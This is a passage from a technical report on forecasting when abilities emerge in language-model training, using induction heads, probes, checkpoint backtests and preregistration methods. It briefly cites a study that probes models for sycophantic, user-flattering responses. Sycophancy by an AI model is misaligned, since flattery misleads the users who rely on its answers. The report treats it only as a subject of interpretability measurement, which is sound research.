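| Wider model and less repetition | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 10 of 10 | 74% |
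| A different artificial language | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 9 of 10 | 61% |
| A new learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time | 5 of 5 | 55% |

The assumption of a fixed delay between alarm and event failed after the second test, so the interval was changed before the third. Halving the learning rate made the delay 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The assumption had held in the first two tests because neither changed the speed of learning much.

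Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to emergence, with a median of 0.843 and a range from 0.739 to 0.898. Dividing 1 by the ends of this range gives the multipliers in the table. If the alarm comes at step 5,500, the forecast is that the ability will appear between about steps 6,100 and 7,480, with a best guess of 6,545.

This interval is almost 1,400 steps wide. In the original 30 runs, the fastest and slowest seeds were only 1,750 steps apart, so the ratio rule narrows the range only a little for a forecaster who has already trained other runs with the same settings. The rule is more useful for new settings, where no such runs exist. In the third test, the actual ratios lay between 1.16 and 1.23, which suggests that a narrower interval might work, but five runs are too few to set one.

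The ratio also suggests that the combined rule's perfect ranking might come mostly from the model's outputs. If the alarm comes at 74% or more of the time to emergence, a lead of 1,900 steps puts it after step 5,000. In the blocked runs of the trap language, the previous-token head had always passed its threshold by step 4,400. If it forms as early in ordinary runs, the copying behaviour must usually determine when the combined alarm sounds. To check this, Howe would need to report how well the behavioural signal alone ranks these runs.

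### Other failed predictions

Some of the failures came from the study's earlier experiments on grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after fitting its training data. Howe set conditions in advance for abandoning particular claims, and four of those conditions were met over the whole project.

In one set of arithmetic runs, no alarm kept its false-alarm rate below 5%. Some of these networks had learned the wrong structure and would never generalise, yet they showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before their jump. Thresholds fitted to arithmetic also failed on handwritten digits, and vice versa. A spectral probe that needed no labels gave 34,200 steps of warning in validation but raised false alarms on fresh runs. It had mostly detected changes that Howe made to training in some runs, rather than the approach of generalisation.

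The fourth condition concerned the delay between the previous-token head forming and the copying ability appearing. The experiment was meant to identify which simple measure of training progress governs this delay, but none of the measures did. The ratio came from a later analysis of the same data, so only the test on five new runs is a proper test of it.

These failures make the successful result more credible, because they show that the same procedure can reject a promising indicator. They also show that the result is specific to cases where we know which component must form first, which nobody knows for most abilities.

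### What public checkpoints can test

Howe applied the same thresholds to seven public suites: five from Pythia, one from OLMo and one from OLMo 2. The previous-token head came first in all seven.

| Family | Last checkpoint before the ability | Previous-token score there | Copy advantage there | First checkpoint with the ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.07 billion tokens | 0.37 | 0.02 nats | 2.1 billion |
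| OLMo | 8 billion tokens | 0.43 | 0.71 nats | 12 billion |
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion tokens | 0.22 | −0.14 nats | 21 billion |

The order, with the induction head forming before the ability appears, is useful evidence because it holds in models that Howe did not train. The timing is much less informative. In OLMo 2, the head had formed by 1 billion tokens while the ability was still absent, but the next checkpoint is at 21 billion, so the lead could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 20 billion tokens.

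Data like these can hardly refute the ratio rule. If the alarm came at 0.9 billion tokens, the rule would predict that the ability appears between 1.00 and 1.22 billion, which the checkpoints can't rule out. Only an alarm before about 0.74 billion tokens (1 divided by 1.36) would refute the rule, because the predicted interval would then end before 1 billion, when the ability was still absent. Howe used public models with at most about 1 billion weights. The 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 has several checkpoints in its first 1,000 steps, so the same measurements on it could narrow the range considerably.

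Pythia has more early checkpoints, and results from them may already contradict the rule. The preprint gives leads of one to eight checkpoints. If these are leads over the ability, any lead of two or more checkpoints is too long for the rule, because the alarm would have come by step 256 and the ability after step 512, a ratio above 2. An eight-checkpoint lead would put the alarm at about step 4, when a high score probably has some other cause. Howe had also predicted that on Pythia the head would have a shorter lead and the loss alarm would perform worse, and was wrong about both.

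All five Pythia suites lacked the ability at step 512 and had acquired it by the next checkpoint, at step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens). They share a batch size and context size, so this fits the equation of Aoyama and colleagues. But with no checkpoints between those steps, the suites could differ in timing by almost a factor of two without the difference being detected.

Van der Wal and colleagues released ten runs at each of five smaller Pythia sizes, so Howe is wrong that public suites contain only one run per configuration. Howe also uses this claim to argue that the suites can't test forecasts for individual seeds. That conclusion still holds for induction heads, because the ten-run sets also have no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000. If their seeds vary as much as the 30 small models did, by a factor of 1.31, all ten runs could easily appear to acquire the ability at the same step.

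*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) also found the public Pythia checkpoints too far apart to follow induction heads, and retrained the 14-million-parameter model, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps for 20,000 steps. Repeating this with ten seeds would allow a proper test on natural text. The ten public GPT-2 runs, with 600 checkpoints each, might allow one without new training if enough of those checkpoints fall around the time induction heads form.

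A forecaster who follows a run beyond the change should track the best score over all heads, not one head's score. In Pythia-1B, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) identified a group of heads whose removal cut copying accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when the ability first formed. Removing the same heads at the end of training made no real difference, because other heads had taken over. The ability can also weaken. In Pythia-70M, Howe saw the best induction score fall from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens, so a correct forecast of emergence doesn't guarantee the finished model will be good at copying.

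### Emergence that depends on the seed

The repeated Pythia runs are more useful for abilities that appear later. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used all 50 runs to study copying a longer string, repeating a word, continuing a numbered list and identifying who receives an object in a sentence with several names. They usually tested one prompt per task and dated emergence to the first checkpoint where the correct token was the most probable.

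Depending on the seed, small models learned to copy the string early, late or never, while all ten models succeeded at both 160 and 410 million weights. Larger models generally learned sooner. This can be consistent with the finding that model size does not affect when induction heads form, because the two studies measured different things. A model can have an induction head that works on random tokens and still fail a particular prompt.

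Part of the variation comes from the choice of prompt. Baherwani and colleagues found that the same model learned different examples of one task at different times. When they used several copying prompts, only seven of the ten largest models solved all of them. A backtest should therefore average over many prompts, because results from a single prompt may reflect the quirks of that prompt.

To find out what changed, the researchers compared the checkpoints just before and after a model solved a task. They imposed the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later checkpoint on the earlier one, without changing its weights. This recovered most of the improvement. The earlier model could already do much of the remaining computation but had not yet learned where to attend.

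Experiments with artificial tasks support this explanation. In one task, the model had to work out whether the number of ones among the relevant cells was odd or even. With 8 cells in total, it learned the task however many were relevant. With 32, it almost always failed to learn it within 10,000 steps unless only one cell or all of them were relevant. In another task, a model with long inputs made no progress in 10,000 steps, but it learned almost at once when the researchers pushed its attention towards the right cells. Models with more heads learned faster, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the pattern. Induction heads may behave differently, because they have to match content, whereas the artificial patterns depended on position.

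Randomness across seeds limits any forecast based only on a run's settings. Suppose 7 of 10 seeds produce a model with some ability. Before training, the best forecast for each new run is a 70% chance, which has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. More accurate scaling laws can't reduce this error because they don't distinguish between seeds. An internal indicator can, but only once the runs that will succeed differ internally from those that won't.

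*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly*, an account of the same research by its first author, goes further and says that we can't predict exactly when a capability will appear even within a single run, with induction heads as an example. Results from Howe's small models suggest that this is too pessimistic for roughly the last sixth of the time before induction heads form, after the previous-token head has appeared. Nobody has shown that anything inside the model distinguishes seeds whose induction heads form early from those whose heads form late before that point.

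The later abilities would give a fairer test of the ratio rule on public checkpoints, because a lead of 16% is longer than Pythia's 1,000-step checkpoint spacing for abilities that emerge after about step 6,400. But the previous-token head is probably the wrong indicator for them. It forms by about 4 billion tokens, or roughly step 1,900, in the two Pythia models that *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* examined, so the ratio would be above 10 for a task that a model learns at step 20,000.

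The attention experiment suggests another indicator. A forecaster knows the right attention pattern for copying in advance and could impose it on every checkpoint up to the cutoff. If the model then succeeds, only the attention pattern is missing. This test would identify runs that are close to acquiring the ability, but it would not show how long they will take to learn the pattern. The forecast would therefore have to be a probability for each future checkpoint, with the share of other seeds that had succeeded by the same step as its baseline.

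## When information is readable long before it is used

For most abilities, forecasters know of no component to watch like the previous-token head, so they usually use a linear probe instead. But a probe can often find the information a task requires at the first checkpoint anyone examines, tens of thousands of steps before the model's answers reflect it, and sometimes even before training begins.

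### Three measurements in six models

Xun measured six Pythia sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to the end of training. (The 2.8B results come from an intact copy of the weights.) Xun gave each model four kinds of task: one tested a simple contrast between answer formats, one added distracting cues, one set the right answer against an answer the model already favoured, and one mixed in related but wrong material.

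The probe score is the AUROC of a linear probe that reads the target variable from the hidden states at one layer.

The output score uses the model's logits rather than a probe. Logits are the scores a model gives every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. Xun subtracted the highest logit of any other token from the logit of the designated answer, and measured how well this margin predicted the correct label, again as an AUROC.

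The steering effect tests whether the probe's direction causally affects the margin. Xun shifted the hidden states along that direction, measured how much the margin changed, and compared this with the change from shifts of the same length in random directions.

The probe score was at least 0.990 at every size from step 1,000 onwards. The output score started near chance and took most of the run to rise:

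| Model | Step 1,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 32,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.647 | 0.527 | 0.607 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.534 | 0.621 | 0.791 | 0.968 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.569 | 0.570 | 0.875 | 0.896 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.524 | 0.561 | 0.752 | 0.909 |

Xun concludes that answers become visible in the output later in larger models. The table doesn't show this clearly, since the 6.9B model passes 0.8 before the 2.8B model does, and the 1B model never passes it. The preprint gives no output scores for the two smallest models.

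Xun gives 0.982 as the lowest probe score on the test items, but also reports three cases at 12B where the test and development scores differed by more than 0.1. The two statements can't both be true of individual cases, so 0.982 is probably an average.

### The missing causal effect

In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the steering effect was within two standard deviations of the random shifts. We would expect about two of the 48 to fall outside that range by chance, and if the combinations were independent, five or more would do so about 7% of the time. Four of the five exceptions were negative, meaning that steering towards the answer made it less likely, and all four came in the first 2,000 steps. The only positive exception, in the 12B model at step 8,000, had disappeared by step 16,000.

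This is weaker evidence than it looks that the models ignore the information. The largest effect anywhere was 0.016 logits, while the typical noise was 0.029 in the 6.9B model and 0.033 in the 12B model, so a small effect would have been hard to distinguish from none in these two models.

The standard shift also had a fixed length of 1, but the typical size of the 12B model's hidden states along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end of training. The shift was therefore about 26 times the typical size at step 1,000 and less than half of it at the end. Xun tried several strengths and found no effect at any of them in the 43 cells, so strength alone doesn't explain those results. It might explain the early harmful effects, because such a large shift could push the hidden states far outside their usual range.

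The model may also use the same information along a different direction. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tested the common practice of deleting a probe's direction and checking whether performance falls. A new probe fitted after the deletion was as accurate as the old one, because the information was still available elsewhere in the hidden states. When Jiang deleted directions until linear probes could no longer recover the information, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their original accuracy. Deleting random directions reduced accuracy by less than 3%. Xun added to a direction instead of deleting it, but in both cases a null result from one direction is weak evidence about the others.

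### An indeterminate verdict

Before collecting the data, Xun fixed a rule for deciding whether model size affects when control over the answer emerges, and whether that control develops steadily during training. For size, Xun fitted a line relating onset step to the logarithm of the number of weights. For time, Xun fitted a line for each model relating a count of developmental milestones to the logarithm of the training step. A 95% confidence interval for the slope gave one verdict if it was wholly below zero, another if it was wholly above, and "indeterminate" otherwise. The verdict on time was the one reached for a majority of the six models.

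Both verdicts were indeterminate. The slope for size was 0.24, with an interval from −0.60 to 0.87. On the time question, three models had intervals below zero and three were indeterminate, so neither result had a majority. The 2.8B model's interval was below zero by only about six trillionths. The rule also forbade lowering thresholds or changing measurements afterwards, and Xun claims no scaling law.

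Xun's explanation is that a single onset time can't describe three quantities that develop at different speeds. That may be right, but with only six sizes and such a wide interval, a real trend in either direction could also have gone undetected.

Xun also reports that information was readable before it was causally used in all 11 cases selected for the ordering analysis. This result is close to circular because the selection required milestones to occur in a set order. The probe score was also already at its ceiling at step 1,000, so nothing measured from that step onwards could come before it.

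The replication on OLMo 2 covered two model sizes. The plan had capped the verdict at "weak" for fewer than three sizes, and Xun reports a "weak" verdict, with smaller effects in the same direction. The preprint gives no figures for these effects.

### An indicator at its ceiling

Suppose a forecaster uses a probe score of 0.99 as a warning that the output score will reach 0.8. The probe score reaches 0.99 by step 1,000 in every model. The output score reaches 0.8 between steps 16,000 and 32,000 in the 6.9B model, between steps 32,000 and 64,000 in the 2.8B and 12B models, and never in the 1B model. The wait after the warning is anywhere from 15,000 to 63,000 steps in the models that reach 0.8.

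No threshold fixes this, because an indicator with almost the same value everywhere can't rank the models. The output score does a little better, since it correctly identifies the 1B model as the one that finished last. At step 16,000, the score was 0.583 in that model and between 0.662 and 0.775 in the other three.

Xun takes the results as strong support for using probes as early-warning sensors. The results do support using probes to detect what the hidden states contain, but a probe that gives its maximum reading from the first checkpoint tested can't warn of anything. Any useful variation would be earlier in training, and Xun used none of Pythia's 11 checkpoints before step 1,000, which include the untrained model.

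### Untrained models and prompt text

Without probing the untrained model too, we can't tell how much of a probe score of 0.99 comes from training. A network with random weights still turns different prompts into different hidden states, and a probe can learn to separate them. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a probe on a randomly initialised BERT, a small text-reading network, could predict to some extent whether a film review was positive. The paper recommends comparing every result with the same analysis on a randomised network, and suggests partly trained checkpoints as a further comparison.

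A backtest needs a separate control for what a probe could learn from the prompt text alone. *Excess Separability* (2026), summarizing earlier work, notes that a sufficiently flexible probe can recover any property that can be computed from the input, so its accuracy is meaningful only when compared with a stated control. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to detect responses that flatter the user, then trained a classifier on the words of the responses alone. The word classifier's AUROC was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower than the probe's for a Gemma model, and 0.03 to 0.08 lower for a Llama model.

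Xun reports neither control, and the OLMo 3 performance probes also lacked a text-only control. The tasks are controlled comparisons between answer formats, and if a prompt's wording reveals its label, a probe could score 0.99 on an untrained model.

He and colleagues ran both controls on Pythia, and their results show why one control is not enough. In one task, the model must identify which of two people receives an object. The prompts come in pairs with the same words in a different order, so counting words can't give the answer. Yet a probe on the untrained 6.9B model was right 92% of the time. On comparisons of two numbers, probes on the untrained model reached 86% to 89%, probably because they could learn a value for each number from the token itself.

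Subject–verb agreement passed both tests. For prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", the probe classified the subject as singular or plural. Its accuracy was 60% on the untrained 6.9B model and 93% at step 512. A classifier given only the prompt's tokens stayed near chance, as did one given random numbers in place of hidden states. The researchers kept all prompts with the same noun together when splitting the data, so a classifier couldn't succeed by memorising that "keys" is plural.

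### How an output matrix can hide an answer

The same agreement task shows how a hidden state can contain an answer that the model doesn't give. The output matrix has one row of weights for each token. If h is the last hidden state and w_v is the row for token v, the token's logit is

ℓ_v = h · w_v

which means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Between two checkpoints, the logit changes by

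Δℓ_v = Δh · w_v + h · Δw_v + Δh · Δw_v.

The first term comes from a change in the hidden state, the second from a change in the output matrix, and the third from both changing together. Someone who sees only the logit can't tell them apart.

Suppose a model's hidden state has two entries. The first is always 1, and the second is 2 after a plural subject and −2 after a singular one. To compare "are" with "is", subtract the output matrix row for "is" from the row for "are" and take the dot product with the hidden state. The model picks "are" if the result is positive and "is" if it is negative. If the difference between the rows is (−0.3, 0.1), the result is −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1 for a plural subject and −0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5 for a singular one. The model picks "is" both times and gets half the prompts right, while a probe on the second entry gets all of them right. If the difference later becomes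 (−0.3, 0.4), the results are 0.5 and −1.1, so the model gets both right, although the hidden states haven't changed.

He et al. found a case in Pythia-1B, at training step 1,000, where information is readable before the model uses it. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model's output matrix at that step scores "is" above "are". The output matrix from the end of training, applied to the same hidden state, scores "are" above "is". Over 320 such prompts, swapping in the final matrix raises accuracy from 80.0% to 92.5%.

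The gain from the swap is fragile, though. Rotating the final matrix beforehand to align it as closely as possible with the one from step 1,000 reduced accuracy to 56.6%. This shows that the answer depends on the matrix, but not that the later matrix is generally better at reading early hidden states. A forecaster at step 1,000 couldn't use the swap anyway, because the final matrix wouldn't exist yet.

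### The early reorganisation

The six measures of change that He and colleagues tested with circular shifts also indicate when the matrix developed. In all three Pythia sizes they studied, the measures were high together between step 512 and about step 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. This timing is least certain for the 6.9B model, where only 222 of 400 repetitions with resampled features gave the same window. In OLMo 2, where the overlap could be chance, the highest-scoring window was from step 9,000 to step 28,000.

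Words also become grouped by meaning around this time. In Pythia-160M, the researchers tested whether a probe on the matrix's rows could recognise 35 categories of words, such as nouns for animals. The probe could recognise all 35 by step 1,000, with the largest gains for most categories coming between steps 128 and 1,000.

The window matters for the dates in earlier studies because it overlaps the interval between checkpoints in which Howe's Pythia models learned to copy repeated sequences. Howe measured copying through the loss, which depends on the output matrix. The matrix could therefore cause part of the delay between the previous-token head forming and copying appearing, though nobody has measured how much.

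The evidence that the matrix lags behind the hidden states is also mixed. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, replacing Pythia-1B's matrix at step 256 with the one from step 1,000 lowered the loss by 1.50 nats. But only 2.3% of the tokens were English, and on those the same replacement raised the loss by 0.73 nats. The best replacement for English lowered the English loss by only 0.05 nats. Pythia was trained mostly on English, so the lag at step 256 was small for most of its training data.

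### The gap by task

The table compares probe accuracy with how often the model ranks the correct word above one alternative. Chance is 0.50 in every column. The table includes only tasks on which the untrained model's probe was near chance.

| Task and model | Probe, untrained | Probe, step 512 | Output, step 512 | Output, step 2,000 | Output, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is" or "are", 6.9B | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
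| Other verbs, 6.9B | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| "Is" or "are", 1B | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Other verbs, 1B | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Verb after a relative clause, 1B | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| "Herself" or "himself", 6.9B | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

In the first four rows, the probe is far ahead of the output at step 512. By the next checkpoint, at step 1,000, the output has started to improve, so the true lead may be only a few hundred steps. For "herself" and "himself", the probe and the output improve together, with no early gap.

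The relative-clause task has prompts such as "The author that admires the senators", followed by "likes" or "like". A probe on the 1B model's hidden states identifies the subject's number perfectly at step 512, but the model's output is still wrong on 21% of prompts at the end of training. A forecast that the output would catch up with the probe would have been wrong. In the 6.9B model, the final gap between probe and output accuracy on this task is 0.25. The final gaps on number comparisons are larger, from 0.37 to 0.55, but the probe also scores high on the untrained model, so these gaps don't show that the model ever worked out the comparison.

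An undeveloped output matrix can't fully explain the early gap either. He and colleagues applied the matrices from other intermediate checkpoints to the hidden states from step 512, and even the best of them left agreement at chance or below. The hidden states had to change before any of these matrices could produce the answer.

### Changing only the output matrix's learning rate

In experiments on models with 31 million weights, He and colleagues tested whether how fast the matrix learns affects the gap. They trained the matrix at a quarter of the normal learning rate, at the normal rate and at four times the normal rate. Its typical feature was strongest at steps 128, 64 and 32, respectively.

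In these runs, the researchers measured the gap using the next token's frequency instead of agreement. They sorted tokens into four frequency bands, trained a probe to predict the next token's band, and compared the probe's accuracy with how often the model's top prediction fell in the correct band. The early gap was larger when the matrix learned more slowly. It closed by step 1,024 in the normal and fast runs and by step 2,048 in the slow one. After that, the model's predictions beat the probe, so the probe's accuracy isn't an upper limit on the output's accuracy.

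A setting the developer chose can therefore make a gap last longer while hardly affecting the final loss. A forecaster who learned the usual delay from one recipe could misjudge it under another. The size of this effect in larger models is unknown. The output matrix holds about 42% of the weights in these small models but about 10% in Pythia-1B.

### When the gap could be an indicator

A gap between probe and output is worth testing as an indicator if the probe starts near chance in the untrained model, improves during training, and leads the output by more than the interval between checkpoints. Agreement meets the first two conditions. Subjects can also be labelled as singular or plural at any point in training, so a probe fitted at step 512 needs no information from later checkpoints. The memorisation classifier did need it, because it was trained on what the finished model had memorised.

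The relative-clause task comes closest to meeting the third condition, since the output takes thousands of steps to improve. But its probe reaches its ceiling by step 512, so the forecaster would have to use when the probe first passed a threshold, and test whether the output improves sooner in runs where the probe passed it sooner. That requires several runs, and He and colleagues had one run of each Pythia size. The ten seeds of Pythia-410M could supply them, if a model that small learns the task.

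He et al. lack a baseline that measures the output more sensitively. They count an answer as correct when its margin is above zero. In the toy example, the early model was right on only half the prompts, yet its margin was always higher for plural subjects (−0.1) than for singular ones (−0.5). Ranking the prompts by margin would have given an AUROC of 1 without using hidden states. A real model's accuracy of 0.50 at step 512 could also come from always choosing "is", so its margins may already have contained the answer. Xun's output score also began near 0.5, but it is an AUROC, so a constant preference for one answer can't explain the gap there.

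He et al. leave the forecasting test to future work. To measure false alarms, the test would need tasks whose answers become readable but never reach the output. It would also have to show that the probe predicts the output's later accuracy better than the output's margins do.

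## Hindsight selection and preregistration

Of the report's five main studies of internal representations, only Howe's made forecasts under a cutoff, and it covered a single capability.

| Study | Cutoff respected | Indicator fixed beforehand | Task held out | Model family held out | Baseline beaten | Lead time reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, RankMe phases | No forecast | No | No | No | None tested | No |
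| Liu and colleagues, submodel probe | No | Partly | No, only questions | No | Yes, but weak ones | No |
| Liu and colleagues, learning curves | No | No | Yes | No | None tested | No |
| Xun, probes and steering | No forecast | Yes | No | Partly | None tested | No |
| Howe, previous-token head | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes, on lead time | Yes |

The submodel probe is rated "partly" because its developers froze its weights before applying it to later checkpoints, but kept no dated record of how they chose its design. They also trained new probes for Apertus, so they didn't test the OLMo probes on another family. Howe did apply fixed thresholds to OLMo models, but could check only the order of events in those models. Xun's replication on OLMo 2 covered two sizes and made no forecast.

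A forecaster who tries many indicators and reports only the one that happened to work could pass the checks on cutoff, baseline and lead time even if that indicator has no predictive value. This is hindsight selection, and it is hard to detect because the failed attempts usually go unreported.

### The best of twenty useless indicators

Suppose a researcher tests 20 candidate indicators on ten training runs, and none of the indicators is related to when an ability emerges. The researcher measures each indicator early in every run and correlates it with the emergence time. At the 5% significance level, each indicator has a 5% chance of showing a significant correlation. If the indicators are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

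The one that passes will also look impressive. The last column gives the typical (median) size of the best Spearman correlation, ignoring its sign.

| Useless indicators tried | Chance that at least one passes | Best correlation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.2 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.7 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.8 |

On ten new runs, the expected correlation of the winning indicator is zero.

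Chance correlations get smaller with more runs. With 30 runs, the best of 20 useless indicators typically reaches a correlation of only about 0.4, so selection among a few dozen candidates can't explain the correlation of 0.977 that Howe found over 30 runs.

Twenty candidates is a modest number. Pythia-410M has 24 layers, so testing three measures at every layer, with five alarm thresholds each, gives 3 × 24 × 5 = 360 versions. Neighbouring layers behave alike, so there are far fewer independent tries. But even if there are only 40, the chance of at least one false success is 87%.

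The forecaster also has to choose the checkpoints, the smoothing and the definition of the target. Liu and colleagues compared the order in which OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 2 7B learned their tasks under five definitions of emergence, and found correlations of 0.89, 0.80, 0.72, 0.58 and 0.49. They report all five, but a less careful researcher could have published only the 0.89.

A researcher can select in hindsight without running every version of the analysis, for example by trying one layer, getting a weak result, and trying others until something works. They may not remember how many attempts it took.

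### Correcting for the search

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 indicators, each has to be significant at the 0.25% level, which requires a correlation of roughly 0.87 across ten runs. The correction is too strict when the indicators are similar to each other.

A permutation test works better in that case. The researcher shuffles the emergence times among the runs, repeats the entire search on the shuffled data and records the best correlation. After a thousand shuffles, the researcher counts how many produced a best correlation at least as high as the real one. In the example with 20 independent useless indicators, about 40% of shuffles would produce a best correlation of 0.7 or more, so a real result of 0.7 would be weak evidence. The test works only if the researcher repeats every choice that influenced the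 original result, including those made by eye.

Preregistration doesn't remove the need to correct for multiple tests. Xun reports one positive result from the preregistered plan, that larger Pythia models are harder to steer away from an answer they already favour. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 0.0006 to 0.291, so it barely excludes zero. But readers can count at least ten such intervals in the study, for different questions. If there were no real effects and the intervals were independent, at least one of ten would exclude zero about 40% of the time. Statisticians disagree about whether to correct across separate questions, but researchers can settle the matter by naming one primary test in the plan.

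### Backtest overfitting

The same problem arises in finance when an investor tests thousands of trading rules on old prices and picks the most profitable one, which often does worse on new prices. Bailey and co-workers called this backtest overfitting and proposed estimating its probability by repeating the selection on many different halves of the data.

The idea also applies to training runs. Ten runs can be divided into a selection group of five and a test group of five in 252 ways. For each division, the researcher finds the best indicator in the selection group and records its rank among all the candidates in the test group. The estimated probability of overfitting is the share of divisions in which the chosen indicator ranks below the median there.

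If every candidate is useless, this happens about half the time on average. If it happens in only 25 of the 252 divisions, or about 10%, the researcher has probably selected something that carries over to other runs. The researcher has to divide whole runs, not individual checkpoints.

A low probability of overfitting doesn't show that the indicator is worth using. It could reliably be the best of 20 internal measures and still forecast worse than the training loss every time. The candidates should therefore include the baselines.

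Baselines should also be tuned as much as the internal indicators they are compared with. Howe gave the loss alarm the best threshold in hindsight, which favoured the baseline and made the internal alarm's longer lead more convincing. Researchers more often put their effort into tuning the method they are proposing. If a study picks the best of 20 internal indicators, it should also pick the best of 20 output measures, using the same runs.

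### Two rising curves

A researcher can also find a misleading correlation on the first attempt, because most quantities change steadily during training. In the invented run below, an internal score and accuracy both rise but are otherwise unrelated.

| Tokens (billions) | Internal score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 20 |
| 20 | 54 | 26 |
| 30 | 62 | 30 |
| 40 | 66 | 39 |
| 50 | 74 | 47 |
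| 60 | 78 | 50 |
| 70 | 86 | 56 |

The score has a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with accuracy, but so does the number of tokens, which anyone can count without examining the model's internal representations.

We can test whether the score adds anything by comparing changes between checkpoints. The score rises by either 4 or 8 each time, and accuracy gains 6 points on average in both cases. The average gain over the following 10 billion tokens also doesn't depend on the size of the rise. Changes in the score therefore don't help predict changes in accuracy over the same interval or the next one.

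Another way to detrend the series is to fit a straight line to each column against tokens and correlate the residuals, which gives a correlation of −0.03.

The token count also gives a more accurate forecast than the score. With a cutoff at 40 billion tokens, a straight line through the four known accuracies predicts 56.2% at 70 billion. Extending the score's trend and converting it to accuracy, with a line fitted to the same four checkpoints, predicts 55.2%. The actual accuracy is 56%, so the errors are 0.2 and 0.8 points.

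Learning curves bend, so a straight line may not remove the whole trend. The logarithm of the token count or the average curve of other seeds often removes more of it.

Detrending by taking differences between checkpoints also increases the noise relative to the signal, and it can remove a real but slowly rising precursor along with the trend. Comparing several runs at the same step avoids this, because every run has seen the same number of tokens and the trend can't create a correlation across runs. Howe's correlation has a similar advantage, because each run contributes a single alarm time and a single emergence time. Li and colleagues measured the correlations between RankMe and accuracy within runs, so the trend could contribute to them.

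### Writing the plan down first

Corrections require an honest count of everything the researcher tried. Preregistration makes the count easier to check, because the researcher publishes or deposits a dated plan before seeing the results. The practice is common in psychology and medicine, and *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) adapts it to studies whose aim is prediction.

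A study of how widely social-media posts spread shows why prediction needs preregistration. A model can predict whether a post will get at least ten reposts with close to 100% accuracy. When the same type of model is used on the same data to predict the number of reposts, it explains only about 35% of the variance. Accuracy is so high in the first version because very few posts reach ten reposts, so a model that always predicts "no" would also be right nearly every time. A researcher who tried both versions might publish only the first.

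The same trick can make a capability forecast look accurate. If a model currently fails 100 questions and will later solve three of them, a forecast that it will solve none is 97% accurate.

The preregistration protocol that Hofman and colleagues tested has two stages. Before fitting anything, the researcher records the question, the outcome, the predictors, the division into training and test data, any filtering, the measure of success and the baselines. The researcher makes a second record after choosing a model and before testing it. Hofman and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to try the protocol's template on an example problem, and found that several might have reported biased estimates of accuracy without it.

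For a checkpoint backtest, the first record would list the cutoff, the target, the baseline, and every indicator under consideration with its layers and thresholds. The forecaster would then use the early checkpoints, or other runs, to choose one indicator and fit the forecasting rule. The second record would contain that rule and the forecasts. The forecaster would open the later checkpoints only after completing the second record.

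A forecaster can do some exploration before the first record. Hofman and colleagues allow researchers to look for missing values and check the range of each variable, but not to examine how the predictors relate to the outcome. Under this rule, a forecaster could compare file hashes and list the saved steps, but couldn't plot RankMe against accuracy.

A plan also gives the forecaster a chance to catch leakage before it happens. Drawing on work by Kapoor and Narayanan, Hofman and colleagues list several forms of it, and the checkpoint studies offer an example of each:

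- Researchers may process the training and test data together, as when they fit one crosscoder to both early and late checkpoints.
- A predictor may contain information about the outcome, such as a function vector averaged only over prompts that the model answered correctly.
- The test data may depend on the training data, as neighbouring checkpoints do.
- The analysis may use the future of a time series, for example by smoothing a learning curve with later scores.

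### How much a dated record proves

Hofman et al. describe two public registries, OSF and AsPredicted, which put their own timestamp on each plan. Howe instead used dated entries in a public code repository. In the usual version-control software, each entry's identifier depends on all the entries before it, so changing an old one would change every later identifier. This protects the order of events as long as someone else has kept a copy, but it doesn't prove the dates, because the author's own computer supplies them.

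Xun kept a log in which each entry is similarly tied to the previous one, and promises to release it with the final version of the paper. Until then, readers can't verify the order of the entries. The log uses MD5, an old hash function that lets someone construct two different files with the same hash. A newer function such as SHA-256 would be safer.

A forecaster who wants to keep a forecast secret can publish only its hash and reveal the text later. Anyone can then check that the text hasn't changed. But hindsight selection is still possible, because someone could publish the hashes of 20 forecasts and reveal only the one that came true. Private entries in a registry have the same problem. The forecaster should announce how many forecasts there are and agree to reveal them all.

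A preregistered plan can allow some changes. During Xun's study, code that combined the results failed, a contaminated set of files had to be replaced and a server restarted. Xun logged each repair before reproducing the affected data and did not change the thresholds or decision rules. A record like this lets readers judge whether a change could have affected the result.

### When the answers are already public

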